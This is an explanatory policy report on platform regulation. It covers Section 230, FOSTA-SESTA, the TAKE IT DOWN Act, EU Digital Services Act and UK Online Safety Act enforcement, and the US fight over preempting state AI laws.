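These sums are small for Meta. Spread over ten years, $17 billion is less than 1% of its 2025 revenue per year. The $942 million it owes in New Mexico is about six days of its 2025 profit, which was roughly $60 billion according to NPR's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M*. A 2023 slide about regulation, shown at the Oakland trial, read, "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine." The required design changes will probably matter more than the money if the auditor can enforce them.

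In October, Meta settled another social media addiction case shortly before a November trial, according to CBS News' *Meta settles lawsuit alleging that social media is addictive, averting November trial* (2026), though Snap remained a defendant. Settlements can bring changes sooner than an appeal would, but they leave the meaning of Section 230 undecided.

### What the First Amendment would still protect

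Defenders of Section 230 reply that critics expect too much from removing it. Keller points out that the First Amendment protects much hate speech and misinformation, so platforms would still have no legal duty to delete such posts if Congress repealed Section 230. The Constitution also limits liability for unlawful speech. The Supreme Court ruled in 1959 that a state could not hold a bookseller strictly liable for an obscene book, because booksellers would then remove lawful books too.

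Repeal could still matter, because Keller, like Judge Wilkinson in *Zeran*, thinks that platforms facing liability would remove a lot of lawful speech. Companies already receive many false complaints under copyright law, sometimes from governments or business rivals, and often find it cheaper to comply. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, argues in *Why Section 230 Is Better Than the First Amendment* (2019) that the First Amendment is a slower and less predictable defense and does not cover every claim that Section 230 does.

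Keller and Goldman are persuasive about libel and other claims over what users write, but their argument applies much less to the 2026 cases. The First Amendment does not generally protect a company that misleads customers about its product, and a limit on overnight notifications does not require anyone to delete a review. Claims over algorithms that choose posts are harder to assess. If courts treat a recommendation as the platform's own speech, as the Third Circuit did in the TikTok case, the company may lose its Section 230 defense but gain a First Amendment one.

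### Thirty years of attempts to amend

Members of Congress have introduced dozens of bills to narrow, condition or repeal Section 230, but only one major narrowing has become law, the 2018 change on sex trafficking. This supports the claim that the statute is hard to amend. The number of bills exaggerates the difficulty, though, because many bills in Congress never have much chance of passing and sponsors often reintroduce the same proposal every two years.

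Industry lobbying partly explains the delay. Large technology companies spent $61.5 million on it in 2024, according to the advocacy group Issue One, cited by Medill News Service. But Section 230's critics also want opposite things. Senators Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, both want to repeal it, Blackburn because she thinks platforms remove too many conservative posts and Durbin because he thinks they leave up too much material that exploits children. An amendment that made companies more cautious about what they host would please Durbin but worsen the problem Blackburn wants to fix.

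Ted Cruz, who once called for full repeal, said at the March hearing he chaired that repeal might lead platforms to censor more to avoid lawsuits. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, objected to treating the statute as untouchable. He noted that Congress renews the law governing the Federal Aviation Administration every five years, although flying has changed much less than the internet. Lima-Strong found little sign that the senators agreed on what to change.

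Congress can sometimes avoid the dispute by leaving Section 230 alone. The Take It Down Act of 2025, which Cruz and Klobuchar led, created a notice-and-takedown system without amending Section 230. It requires platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent after a victim reports them. The Stop CSAM Act, which would let victims sue platforms that knowingly host child sexual abuse material, passed the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously. Narrow bills like these win support more easily because almost nobody defends the material they target.

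In December 2025 Durbin and Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, tried the opposite approach with the Sunset Section 230 Act, which would repeal the whole section two years after becoming law. The bill had five Republican and five Democratic sponsors. One of them, Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, described it as a way to make technology companies negotiate, since they could either accept reforms now or lose their immunity permanently. The bill had not reached the Senate floor when Durbin and Hawley promoted it after the New Mexico verdict. Blumenthal said that the Kids Online Safety Act, a separate bill that would leave Section 230 in place, had stronger bipartisan support.

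The two-year deadline would end companies' protection unless Congress acted, so they could no longer keep it merely by blocking a bill. But Congress would still have to agree on a replacement. If it couldn't, small forums would be most at risk, and members would come under pressure to postpone the deadline, as Congress repeatedly postponed the expiration of the ban on internet access taxes.

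## What did Congress achieve by narrowing Section 230 in 2018?

Congress has significantly narrowed Section 230 only once, in a 2018 law usually called FOSTA-SESTA, or FOSTA, after the House and Senate bills it combined. The law was supposed to let victims and prosecutors pursue websites that help sex traffickers. But federal authorities had already used older laws to seize its main target, the classified advertising site Backpage, and prosecutors hardly used FOSTA in its first three years.

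### Backpage and the victims who lost in court

Until 2010, Craigslist was the leading site for commercial sex. That September, it removed its "adult" section under pressure from 17 state attorneys general, and buyers and sellers moved to Backpage, according to *Sex Trafficking* (2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress.

Several young women whom traffickers had advertised on Backpage when they were minors sued the company. They said it had designed its "escorts" section to suit traffickers, for example by removing dates and locations from photographs and letting advertisers hide their email addresses. In March 2016 the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, ruled that Section 230 protected these editorial choices, as Bloomberg Law's *Backpage Not Liable for Claim It Enabled Sex Trafficking* (2016)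 reported. The women therefore lost before they could try to prove what Backpage had intended.

They asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. Their *Reply Brief of Petitioners* (2016) pointed out that Backpage did not deny that the ruling protected even intentional participation in child trafficking. The company had answered that this "is precisely what the statute does". The Court declined.

Section 230 has never blocked federal criminal charges, however. Federal authorities seized Backpage on April 6, 2018, and prosecutors relied mainly on racketeering and money laundering laws. President Trump signed FOSTA five days later. The government did not need FOSTA to shut Backpage down, but victims still had a good argument that they needed it to sue.

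### What the law changed

The House passed the bill by 388 to 25 in February 2018 and the Senate by 97 to 2 in March, according to Ifrah Law's *Congress Passes the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking* (2018). Some technology companies and free-speech advocates opposed it. According to Ripon Advance, Senator Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, had led a two-year investigation that concluded Backpage knowingly helped traffickers.

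FOSTA made changes in three areas:

- **Federal crime.** It became a felony to run an online service with the intent to promote or facilitate another person's prostitution. The maximum sentence is 25 years if the operator promotes the prostitution of five or more people, or recklessly disregards the fact that its conduct contributed to sex trafficking. People injured by these aggravated offenses can sue for damages.
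- **State enforcement.** Section 230 no longer blocks state criminal charges for conduct that would violate the federal ban on sex trafficking. The same applies to the new federal crime, in places where promoting prostitution is illegal. State attorneys general can also bring civil suits for their residents under federal trafficking law.
- **Civil suits.** Section 230 no longer bars a victim's claim under the existing federal trafficking statute, provided that the conduct behind the claim violated the criminal ban on sex trafficking.

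That last condition limited how much the law could help victims like those who had sued Backpage.

### How often prosecutors used it

Congress had required a report on the new provisions, which GAO published in June 2021. GAO identified at least 11 federal criminal cases against people who controlled commercial sex sites between 2014 and 2020. Only one included an aggravated FOSTA charge. Prosecutors had brought that case in June 2020 against the owner of cityxguide.com, and it was still pending in March 2021. Nobody had received restitution under the new provisions. One person had sued for damages under them and other laws, but the court had dismissed the case.

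Prosecutors had used the law more than once, although people often summarize the report as saying they had used it only once. A footnote mentions another case, in Oklahoma in 2019, with a charge under the basic version of the crime. That case hardly helps the law's defenders, because the judge acquitted the defendant on that charge before it reached the jury.

Justice Department officials told GAO that FOSTA was new and that the older charges had worked well. They also could not apply it to anything done before April 11, 2018. GAO's Gretta Goodwin said in Filter's *Federal Watchdog* that it might be premature to call the law useless after three years. She noted that prosecutors had a reason to use it because its maximum sentence was 25 years, compared with five to 20 years for the older charges. The law therefore gave federal prosecutors a heavier penalty for conduct they could mostly punish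 already.

### What happened to websites and the people who used them

Craigslist closed its personal ads section in March 2018, after the Senate vote. The closure is the clearest sign that FOSTA itself changed what companies did, because the government had not yet seized Backpage. It also shows that a cautious company may remove lawful ads to avoid legal risk. Many of the ads were from people looking for a date, but dropping the section was safer than working out which ones were selling sex.

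The changes after April are harder to attribute. Many operators moved their servers and domain registrations overseas, mainly to Europe, and no single site replaced Backpage. Sellers turned to social media, to "hobby boards" where buyers review sex workers, and to "sugar dating" sites that match people for paid relationships. According to a 2019 FBI document, the bureau's ability to find trafficking victims and perpetrators had fallen significantly since the Backpage seizure. Backpage had generally answered legal requests for information, but requests through foreign governments could take months or years.

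GAO said it could not separate FOSTA's effects from those of the government's seizure of Backpage, because the two came five days apart. The New Republic nonetheless took GAO's report as evidence that FOSTA had pushed sex work ads to the margins. The seizure deprived the FBI of a cooperative source of evidence, and that would have happened without FOSTA.

The same difficulty affects research on sex workers' safety. Brookings' *The politics of Section 230 reform* says studies suggest that the law probably put sex workers at greater risk, because those who lost the websites they used for advertising and communication had to work on the street. This is plausible, but a study that compares their lives before and after April 2018 measures the combined effect of the new law and the loss of Backpage. Researchers also cannot draw a random sample of people in an illegal trade. The evidence is a good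 reason to worry about closing such sites, but it doesn't show how much of the harm came from changing Section 230.

Data on advertising show that advertisers moved to other sites after April 2018, but not whether trafficking rose or fell. GAO used federal trafficking cases collected by the Human Trafficking Institute, a nonprofit. Of the 466 cases active in 2019 with public information on how defendants found buyers, 390 (84%) mainly involved the internet. After April 2018, new cases involved Backpage less often and other sites more often. But these figures cover only the cases that prosecutors chose to bring, and the number of new cases had been falling since 2015, largely because the Justice Department was bringing fewer of them.

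### The case for the law

Supporters can fairly reply that counting prosecutions is a poor way to judge a deterrent, because if a site's owner closes it for fear of prison, there is nobody to charge. GAO reported that operators moved abroad to try to avoid American prosecution, so they took the threat seriously, though some of their fear must have come from watching the government seize Backpage. No dominant site replaced Backpage, which may also have made it harder for traffickers to reach buyers. By contrast, after Craigslist closed its adult section in 2010, Backpage soon became the market leader.

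Their argument about access to court is stronger in principle. Under the Backpage ruling, a company could defeat a trafficking victim's suit without answering the accusation that it had deliberately helped her trafficker. Few people who support Section 230 as a protection for message boards would defend that result. Even if few people use it, a right to sue also gives companies a reason to settle or change their practices, provided victims have a realistic chance of winning.

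### How courts narrowed it

In *Doe v. Reddit* (2022), victims and parents sued Reddit over sexual images of children that users had posted. They said the company had profited from the forums where the images appeared and done too little to remove them. The trafficking statute normally lets a victim sue a business that benefited from a trafficking venture it knew or should have known about, such as a motel that ignored obvious signs. The Ninth Circuit held that FOSTA's exception to Section 230 is narrower. A victim has to show that the website itself committed the crime, which requires it to have actually known about the trafficking and taken part in it.

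The court applied the condition that Congress had written into the exception, so the problem was mainly in the drafting. The women who sued Backpage might have met that condition, since they accused it of deliberately helping traffickers, but most people suing a large general-purpose service could not. *DC Circuit Upholds FOSTA's Constitutionality by Narrowing It* (Goldman, 2023) lists a later trafficking suit against Snap that also failed because of Section 230.

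The Woodhull Freedom Foundation, a sexual freedom group, challenged the new crime under the First Amendment. It feared that the law's words "promote or facilitate" could cover a website with safety advice for sex workers. In July 2023, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the law but read those words narrowly, to mean aiding and abetting prostitution, which the Constitution doesn't protect. *DC Circuit Upholds FOSTA* (Woodhull Freedom Foundation, 2023) explains that they do not cover arguing for legalization or educating people about prostitution.

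This ruling gave people who write about sex work much better protection from prosecution, but it came five years after the law took effect. Techdirt's *DC Circuit Says FOSTA Is Perfectly Constitutional, Nothing To See Here* objects that many companies still refuse to host such material to avoid lawsuits. Companies gain little from hosting it, so a favorable ruling may not lead them to allow it.

FOSTA's criminal provision was vague enough to worry companies that had nothing to do with trafficking, and its civil provision was so hard to satisfy that few victims could use it.

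### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Congress tried a different design in the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law on May 19, 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic fakes made with AI. It also requires platforms to remove such an image, and any identical copies they know of, within 48 hours of a valid request. Platforms had a year to set up a process for these requests.

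| | FOSTA-SESTA | TAKE IT DOWN Act |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Promotion of prostitution and sex trafficking | Intimate images published without consent |
| What a platform must do | No specific task | Remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request |
| What puts a platform at risk | Intending to promote prostitution, or knowingly taking part in trafficking | Failing to act on a valid request |
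| Who can act against a platform | Prosecutors, state attorneys general and victims | The FTC |

A platform can tell much more easily whether it has complied with the second law, and so can the person in the picture. She doesn't have to prove what the company knew, because she informs it in her request. But if the company ignores her, she can't sue it under the act. She has to complain to the FTC and hope the agency acts.

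The act encourages platforms to remove too much, a weakness that Judge Wilkinson would have recognized from *Zeran*. As the law firm Latham & Watkins points out, a platform that removes an image in good faith is protected from "any claim" over the removal, even if the image turns out to be lawful. If the platform wrongly leaves an image up, it may face a penalty. Most companies will presumably delete whatever people report, and the act has no counter-notice procedure like the one in copyright law. Still, a false report can remove only a particular image, which is a smaller loss than the closure of Craigslist's personal ads.

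The Take It Down Act's first results came from criminal cases. James Strahler of Ohio was the first person convicted under it, and in September 2026 a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison. 404 Media's *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reports that his devices held over 3,000 abuse images, some real and some made with AI. He had also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and other offenses, so only part of the sentence is due to the new law.

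In June 2026 the Justice Department seized web domains under the act for the first time, taking over two sites that hosted fake pornography of famous women. TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) reports that French investigators counted about 300,000 images of 14,000 people on the main site. Italian police had alerted the American authorities, and French police arrested a man they accused of helping to run the site.

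By July, prosecutors had won three cases, each involving several victims, according to a Court Watch report described in Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026). The report suggested that the law would do less about isolated cases, such as a man who makes one fake image of a former girlfriend. Federal prosecutors probably won't pursue many of those. The removal duty could help her more, because it applies to a single image even if no one charges the man who made it.

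The FTC (2026) began enforcing that duty on May 19, 2026, after reminding 15 companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, of the deadline. It later warned 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude, that they appeared to be breaking the law, but added that this was not a formal finding. In September the agency was still asking the public to report platforms that missed the deadline, and by early December it had apparently not sued or fined any.

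Penalties can reach $53,088 per violation. A platform that ignored 1,000 requests could owe about $53 million if each counted as a separate violation. That would ruin most nudify sites, but it equals little more than two hours of Meta's 2025 revenue.

### Late correction and drafting

FOSTA's record is weak evidence that late correction generally fails, because Congress could have avoided much of what went wrong. It could have let victims sue websites on the same terms as they can sue motels, or defined the new crime as narrowly as the court eventually did. Each choice would have had drawbacks. The motel standard would have exposed ordinary platforms to suits over trafficking they should have noticed, which would have led many to remove more lawful posts. But Congress could have limited that standard to sites that make most of their money from sex ads.

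The TAKE IT DOWN Act is better drafted for the harm it addresses, partly because that harm is easier to define. A moderator can often recognize an intimate image, and the person in it can say she did not consent. Trafficking ads rarely show that anyone is being forced, according to Justice Department officials, so a 48-hour removal rule would not work nearly as well for those ads.

Existing law is sometimes enough to act against platforms without changing Section 230. The FTC and Utah used consumer protection law, as New Mexico did in its first trial against Meta, to sue the owner of Pornhub for misleading people about its efforts against child abuse material. In a settlement, the company agreed to verify the age and consent of everyone shown on its sites and accepted a $15 million penalty, with $10 million suspended, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Trade Commission and Utah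 adopted proposed order settling lawsuit*.

Better drafting can't solve every problem caused by acting late. By 2018 the people who bought and sold sex online had many other sites to use, and operators could move abroad. The same is true of fake pornography. An American removal order has little effect on a site with no staff or money in the United States unless another country's police are willing to help.

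## What could Europe and Britain change by regulating platforms late?

The European Union adopted the Digital Services Act (DSA) in 2022, and Britain passed the Online Safety Act a year later. Neither had given platforms an immunity as broad as Section 230's, so their legislatures could add duties without first removing much legal protection. But the companies they wanted to regulate were already very large and mostly foreign. If Collingridge was right about late control, both governments should have found it slow and expensive to change what those companies did.

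### The Digital Services Act

The DSA keeps the E-Commerce Directive's conditional protection for companies that host users' posts, as the law firm De Bandt explains. The Act also adds duties about how companies run their services, which grow with the size of the service.

Suppose the dentist falsely accused of reusing needles works in Antwerp. The company that runs the message board has to give her an easy way to report the post. If it removes the post, it has to tell the author why. The author can then appeal to the company, unless the company is small enough to be exempt from running an appeals system.

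The strictest duties apply to services that at least 45 million people in the EU, about 10% of the population, use every month. Peers (2026), a law professor at Royal Holloway, University of London, notes that the European Commission, the EU's executive body, decides which services qualify and enforces the rules on them. Its enforcement list had 28 services in November 2026, most of them American or Chinese. A service can also leave the list. When the adult site Stripchat fell below the threshold in 2025, its extra duties ended four months later.

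At least once a year, each of these services has to assess the "systemic" risks it creates, such as the spread of illegal products or harm to children, and take steps to reduce them. It also has to pay for an independent audit, publish a searchable archive of its advertisements and give researchers access to public data. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead*. For Meta, 6% of 2025 revenue would be about $12 billion.

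These duties began to apply to the first large services in August 2023. The rest of the DSA took effect for other companies in February 2024.

### The Online Safety Act

The British law requires companies to assess how people could use their services to commit certain crimes, and to take proportionate steps to prevent such use. Services that children are likely to use must also protect them from some legal material, such as pornography and posts that encourage self-harm. The dentist would gain little from this law, because libel is not a crime in Britain.

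Ofcom, the communications regulator, writes codes of practice that describe what companies should do. A company can meet its duties by following the codes or by showing that another method works equally well. Ofcom can revise the codes without a new act of Parliament, as it did in November 2026 when it strengthened the rules on child sexual abuse material (Ofcom, *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online*, 2026).

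The main duties took effect in three steps during 2025:

- On January 17, sites that publish their own pornography had to check visitors' ages.
- On March 17, the duties on illegal content began.
- On July 25, the children's safety duties began, which extended age checks to sites where users post pornography.

Ofcom opened an enforcement program on age checks the day before the first of these dates, according to its *Enforcement Programme to protect children from encountering pornographic content* (2025). Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

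### Three European fines

The Commission issued its first DSA fine, of €120 million, on December 5, 2025, against X (formerly Twitter). It objected that X's blue checkmarks misled people about whether the company had verified an account, that its advertising archive was inadequate, and that it obstructed researchers who wanted data. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* describes the obstacles researchers faced. X paid the fine while challenging the decision in court, according to TechCentral.ie's *X pays €120m fine to Europe over Digital Services Act violation* (2026).

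| Company | Investigation opened | Fine | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | December 2023 | €120 million, December 2025 | Paid, with a court challenge |
| Temu | October 2024 | €200 million, May 2026 | Commission has accepted its action plan |
| AliExpress | March 2024 | €550 million, July 2026 | Company has said it will appeal |

Temu and AliExpress are Chinese-owned shopping sites. The Commission found that Temu had not properly assessed the risk of illegal products, as Slaughter and May's *European Commission fines Temu €200 million under the DSA* explains.

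The case against AliExpress was more detailed. *AliExpress fine* (Stan, 2026) reports that counterfeit clothes, unsafe toys and dangerous cosmetics stayed on sale for weeks after being flagged. AliExpress judged its moderation by a single flattering measure, did not check whether it had enough reviewers and failed to enforce its penalties against bad sellers. Its recommendation system also promoted illegal products. *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) adds that the company could face further periodic penalties if it does not correct these failures. AliExpress plans to appeal, DW reported.

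Each case took 19 to 28 months from the opening of the investigation to the fine. The Commission opened its first cases against Meta in the spring of 2024 and had not fined the company under the DSA by early December 2026.

The Chinese-owned companies received €750 million of the €870 million in fines. The Commission may have been more cautious with American companies, which have their government's support. But it is also easier to prove that a toy is unsafe than that a feed is harmful. Tech Policy Press' *EU turns to online marketplaces after record AliExpress fine* notes that the board of national regulators had identified illegal products as one of the most persistent risks on large platforms.

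### British fines and the companies that don't pay

Ofcom has issued more fines, but they are much smaller. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), an October 2026 letter to a House of Lords committee, reports 31 fines against 11 providers, totaling more than £7 million. Two providers had paid a combined £135,000, less than 2% of the total.

Griffiths, who runs Ofcom's online safety work, said the agency had started with small services that posed specific risks. Most are abroad and have no assets in Britain for bailiffs to seize, and some have registered in countries that require little information about a company's owners. He expects large companies to be more likely to pay. That is plausible, but Ofcom has had little chance to test it so far.

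Ofcom can ask a court to cut a site off from payment companies and advertisers or to block it in Britain, but only while the site is still breaking the rules. An operator can therefore block British visitors, ignore its fine, and easily reopen the site to them later. Griffiths suggested that Parliament let Ofcom seek these orders whenever a fine goes unpaid. He also wants orders that automatically cover copies of a banned site.

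Ofcom can have an effect even when its fines go unpaid. In September 2026 it fined a pornography provider £700,000 for lacking age checks and another £30,000 for not answering a request for information. The site had by then introduced age checks (Ofcom, 2026). The provider cannot have paid in full by the time of Griffiths' letter a month later, but Ofcom mainly wanted the checks. Two months earlier, Ofcom had fined the operator of another adult site, Fapello.com, £630,000 for age-verification "failings" (McGrady, 2026).

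Larger companies are now under investigation. In September Ofcom opened a case against Aylo, which owns Pornhub, over whether its age checks keep children out (Ofcom (2026)). Another investigation concerns Grok, the chatbot on X. In October X gave Ofcom its first quarterly report on how it responds when users flag suspected hate and terrorist content (Ofcom (2026)).

### What changed on the platforms

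The clearest result came from an early DSA case that ended without a fine. In April 2024 TikTok introduced TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos, in France and Spain. The Commission demanded information on April 17. Five days later it opened proceedings and warned that it intended to order a suspension. TikTok suspended the rewards two days later, and in August it made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU. The timing strongly suggests that TikTok acted because of the Commission's pressure.

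Meta's changes are more modest. On November 30, 2026, the Commission accepted binding commitments from Meta to make it easier to report illegal posts and to appeal its removal decisions. Meta has four months to carry them out, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. CNA's *Meta avoids EU fine after pledge to make reporting illicit posts easier* (2026) reports that the EU's technology chief said people would no longer have to click up to 20 times to flag illegal content. A shorter form will probably produce more reports, but Meta still has to act on them.

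X promised to improve its advertising archive and to stop using its terms of service to block eligible researchers from automatically collecting public data. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), the company has six months to make these changes, followed by an independent audit. The Commission accepted the plan with added clarifications, although the board of national regulators had judged it insufficient, mainly because of its audit measures.

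The yearly risk assessments have a weaker record so far. On December 3 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not done enough about scam advertisements, which had appeared billions of times in the EU, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*. Some of the ads used fake AI images of public figures claiming to have made money from an investment. Xinhua's *EU says Meta breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that Meta identified the risk in its first four yearly assessments and that the risk stayed largely the same throughout.

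If the finding is correct, Meta described a serious problem to its regulator for several years without solving it. But the assessments gave the Commission a written record to use against the company. American plaintiffs had obtained such a record only through a leak and court orders. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), an article for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, presents 2026 as a test of these assessments, especially on children's safety and addictive design.

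All of this evidence is about what companies did. It does not show whether fewer children saw pornography or fewer people lost money to scams. To find out, researchers would have to separate the effects of the laws from the effects of everything else that changed in the same years.

### Compliance costs, forums and VPNs

Good figures on compliance costs are scarce. One known cost is the Commission's yearly supervision fee for the largest services, which is capped at 0.05% of a company's worldwide profit. For Meta, the cap would be about $30 million based on its 2025 profit. Meta surely spends much more than that on lawyers, auditors and engineers for compliance, but the total could still be small compared with its revenue.

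The usual objection is that such rules hurt smaller companies more. Techdirt quotes an Economist article arguing that complex European rules protected American giants, because Google or OpenAI can easily absorb the cost while European rivals are too small to do so. This is a better objection to privacy law, The Economist's example, than to the DSA, whose most expensive duties apply only to services with more than 45 million users.

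It is also a fair criticism of the Online Safety Act, which covers volunteers who run small forums. In December 2024 the operator of LFGSS, a London cycling forum, announced that it would close before the illegal content duties began, because the legal risk was too great for an individual. Such announcements show that the law frightened people it was not aimed at, but they don't show how many forums closed for good. Griffiths' account of Ofcom's priorities suggests that a cycling forum was never a likely target. But cautious people react to what a law might allow, as Craigslist did with FOSTA, and Ofcom had no enforcement record to reassure them.

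Age checks had the more immediate side effect of leading many people in Britain to use virtual private networks (VPNs), which send a user's traffic through another country so that a website does not recognize a British visitor. When the duties began in July 2025, the VPN provider Proton reported that British sign-ups had risen more than tenfold. It is unclear from that figure how many of the new customers were children, since adults who did not want to show a porn site their identity documents also had a reason to sign up. The checks can still keep a nine-year-old from finding pornography by accident, although a determined 16-year-old can probably get around them.

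### Pressure from Washington

Regulating foreign companies late also meant regulating companies with a powerful government behind them. In July 2026 American lawmakers urged President Trump to investigate the DSA and the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). They wanted him to use Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows US tariffs in response to foreign practices that burden American business.

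Two days later the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act. Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said the United States would investigate its trade practices (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*). Feng (2026) reports in the Chinese business outlet Yicai that Trump expected to impose high tariffs soon. The American trade representative complained that the EU's fines on Google alone came to more than 2% of the EU's budget. A trade specialist told Feng that such tariffs could hit European exporters that have nothing to do with technology.

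This is a disadvantage of acting after American companies had become dominant, though the fine that provoked the threat came from a different law. The threat did not stop DSA enforcement against Meta, since the Commission announced the commitments on reporting and the scam advertising finding four months later. Outsiders cannot tell whether the threat made the Commission slower or its fines smaller.

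### The Court of Justice and algorithms

On June 16, 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, narrowed the protection for hosting companies. One of the two cases it decided concerned Coyote, a French driving app whose users alert each other to roadside police checks. Coyote challenged a rule that lets France ban such alerts at certain checks. The French court hearing the case asked whether Coyote could escape liability because its users supplied the information.

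A hosting company is protected only if it neither knows about nor controls what users post. It has control when its algorithm determines whether, how and in what order information reaches other users, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Information society services* (2026). Coyote could therefore be liable even if no employee had read an alert.

Lawyers disagree about how far this goes. Linklaters' *EU*, an analysis by a London law firm, notes that the DSA replaced the directive the court was interpreting, but the DSA's preamble also refers to "knowledge of, or control over" information. The result under the DSA might therefore be the same. Conventus Law's reprint, *EU*, includes the firm's conclusion that the protection would be largely worthless for many modern platforms.

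The Irish law firm Matheson reads the ruling more narrowly in *CJEU clarifies the limits of the hosting safe harbour for online platforms*. It says a service can still categorize and index posts, and that the judges cited with approval an earlier decision that let YouTube recommend videos based on a user's preferences without losing protection. A company loses protection only when its algorithm does more than this. The Irish Examiner's *EU Court of Justice ruling may have just radically changed social media* adds that the judgment never mentions the DSA.

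The narrow reading fits the earlier YouTube decision better, but the court's description of control also fits most social media feeds. National courts will have to decide when recommending content counts as control. A company that loses the protection is not automatically liable, because the person suing still has to prove a claim under national law.

EFF's *New EU Court of Justice Ruling on Platform Liability* (2026) argues that Coyote was a poor case for settling this question because it relays traffic alerts and does not rank posts as a social network does. Mike Masnick of Techdirt predicts that only Google, Meta and TikTok could afford to recommend anything if they were liable for the content. He may be exaggerating, but the ruling has no size threshold, so his concern about small companies applies much more to the ruling than to the DSA's duties.

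The Third Circuit reached a similar result in the TikTok case by treating recommendations as the company's own speech. Schonander and MacCarthy see the European ruling and the American verdicts over addictive design as part of one reaction against the exemptions of the 1990s. Courts in both places have changed the rules for algorithms without waiting for legislatures, and companies now have less certainty than either law was meant to give them.

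### What waiting cost and what it taught

Much of this record fits Collingridge's claim that late control is slow and costly. The Commission took years to reach its first fines, Ofcom could not collect most of the fines it imposed, and the EU faced a threat of tariffs. Neither law has done much to change market structure. A teenager whose friends are on Instagram still has little reason to join a safer rival. The DSA leaves competition mainly to the Digital Markets Act.

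Regulating late was still feasible. Concentration made supervision easier in one respect, because the Commission could reach most of the European public through 28 services. The EU also had no ruling like *Zeran* to undo. European companies and their American competitors had been answering complaints about illegal posts for two decades, so the DSA extended a duty they already had.

Waiting also gave legislators more information. Masnick, who dislikes the DSA, grants that it came out of a long process in which regulators understood the tradeoffs. In July 2026 the Commission issued preliminary findings against Facebook and Instagram over features that nobody writing a law in 1996 could have named. MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) lists them as infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalized recommendations.

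The DSA's central duty is to assess risks every year and reduce them, and a legislature could have written that in 2000 without knowing what the risks would be. If the duty had applied only to platforms with at least 45 million users, it would have cost start-ups nothing until they reached that size. Waiting was more useful for the specific rules, such as data access for researchers, which respond to problems people had already run into.

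A general duty also lets regulators act early on new products and features. The Commission designated Facebook 19 years after the site opened, but it stopped TikTok Lite's rewards within weeks of their introduction. In August 2026 it designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, less than four years after OpenAI released it. That category fits a chatbot imperfectly, and it is not yet clear how well duties written for search results will suit a chatbot's answers.

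## How do the two sides use this history in the fight over state AI laws?

Several proposals since 2025 would stop states from regulating AI developers, and both supporters and opponents cite 1990s internet policy. American lawmakers disagree about whether Congress is about to make AI harder to regulate later, as Section 230's broad immunity did with platforms. The European Union had no such immunity to undo, which is partly why it could add duties for platforms in 2022.

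### From a moratorium to a floor

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. In the Senate, Marsha Blackburn briefly agreed with Ted Cruz on a five-year version, then led an amendment to remove the moratorium. Cruz told the Daily Caller News Foundation that few Republicans would want to defy the president. Days later, on July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

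The administration then acted without Congress that December, when Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But a president cannot repeal a state law by order, so on March 20, 2026, the White House published a framework for legislation. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the framework would preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and would bar states from regulating AI development, which the White House called inherently interstate. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children.

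In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the draft Great American AI Act. It would create federal safety duties in exchange for a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. The White House was negotiating a different trade, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*. Congress would block state AI regulation for three years and pass the Kids Online Safety Act, age verification rules and the NO FAKES Act, which covers digital imitations of real people.

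Blackburn led the drafting of that package. It fits her objection to the 2025 moratorium, that Congress should not stop states from protecting people until it had passed its own protections. But rules for social media and digital imitations would not replace a state law on testing dangerous models.

On July 1 the FTC asked for comments on a policy statement addressing preemption. On July 23 Obernolte and Trahan, with four other sponsors, introduced a revised part of their draft as the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). By September Cruz was negotiating a separate Senate bill with Amy Klobuchar and Majority Leader John Thune.

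Democrats won the House in November. On November 19, before the new majority took office, Trahan released an updated summary of the FRONTIER Act and called for floor preemption, which would let states set stricter rules than the federal ones. She had not yet released the full bill text, according to Targeted News Service.

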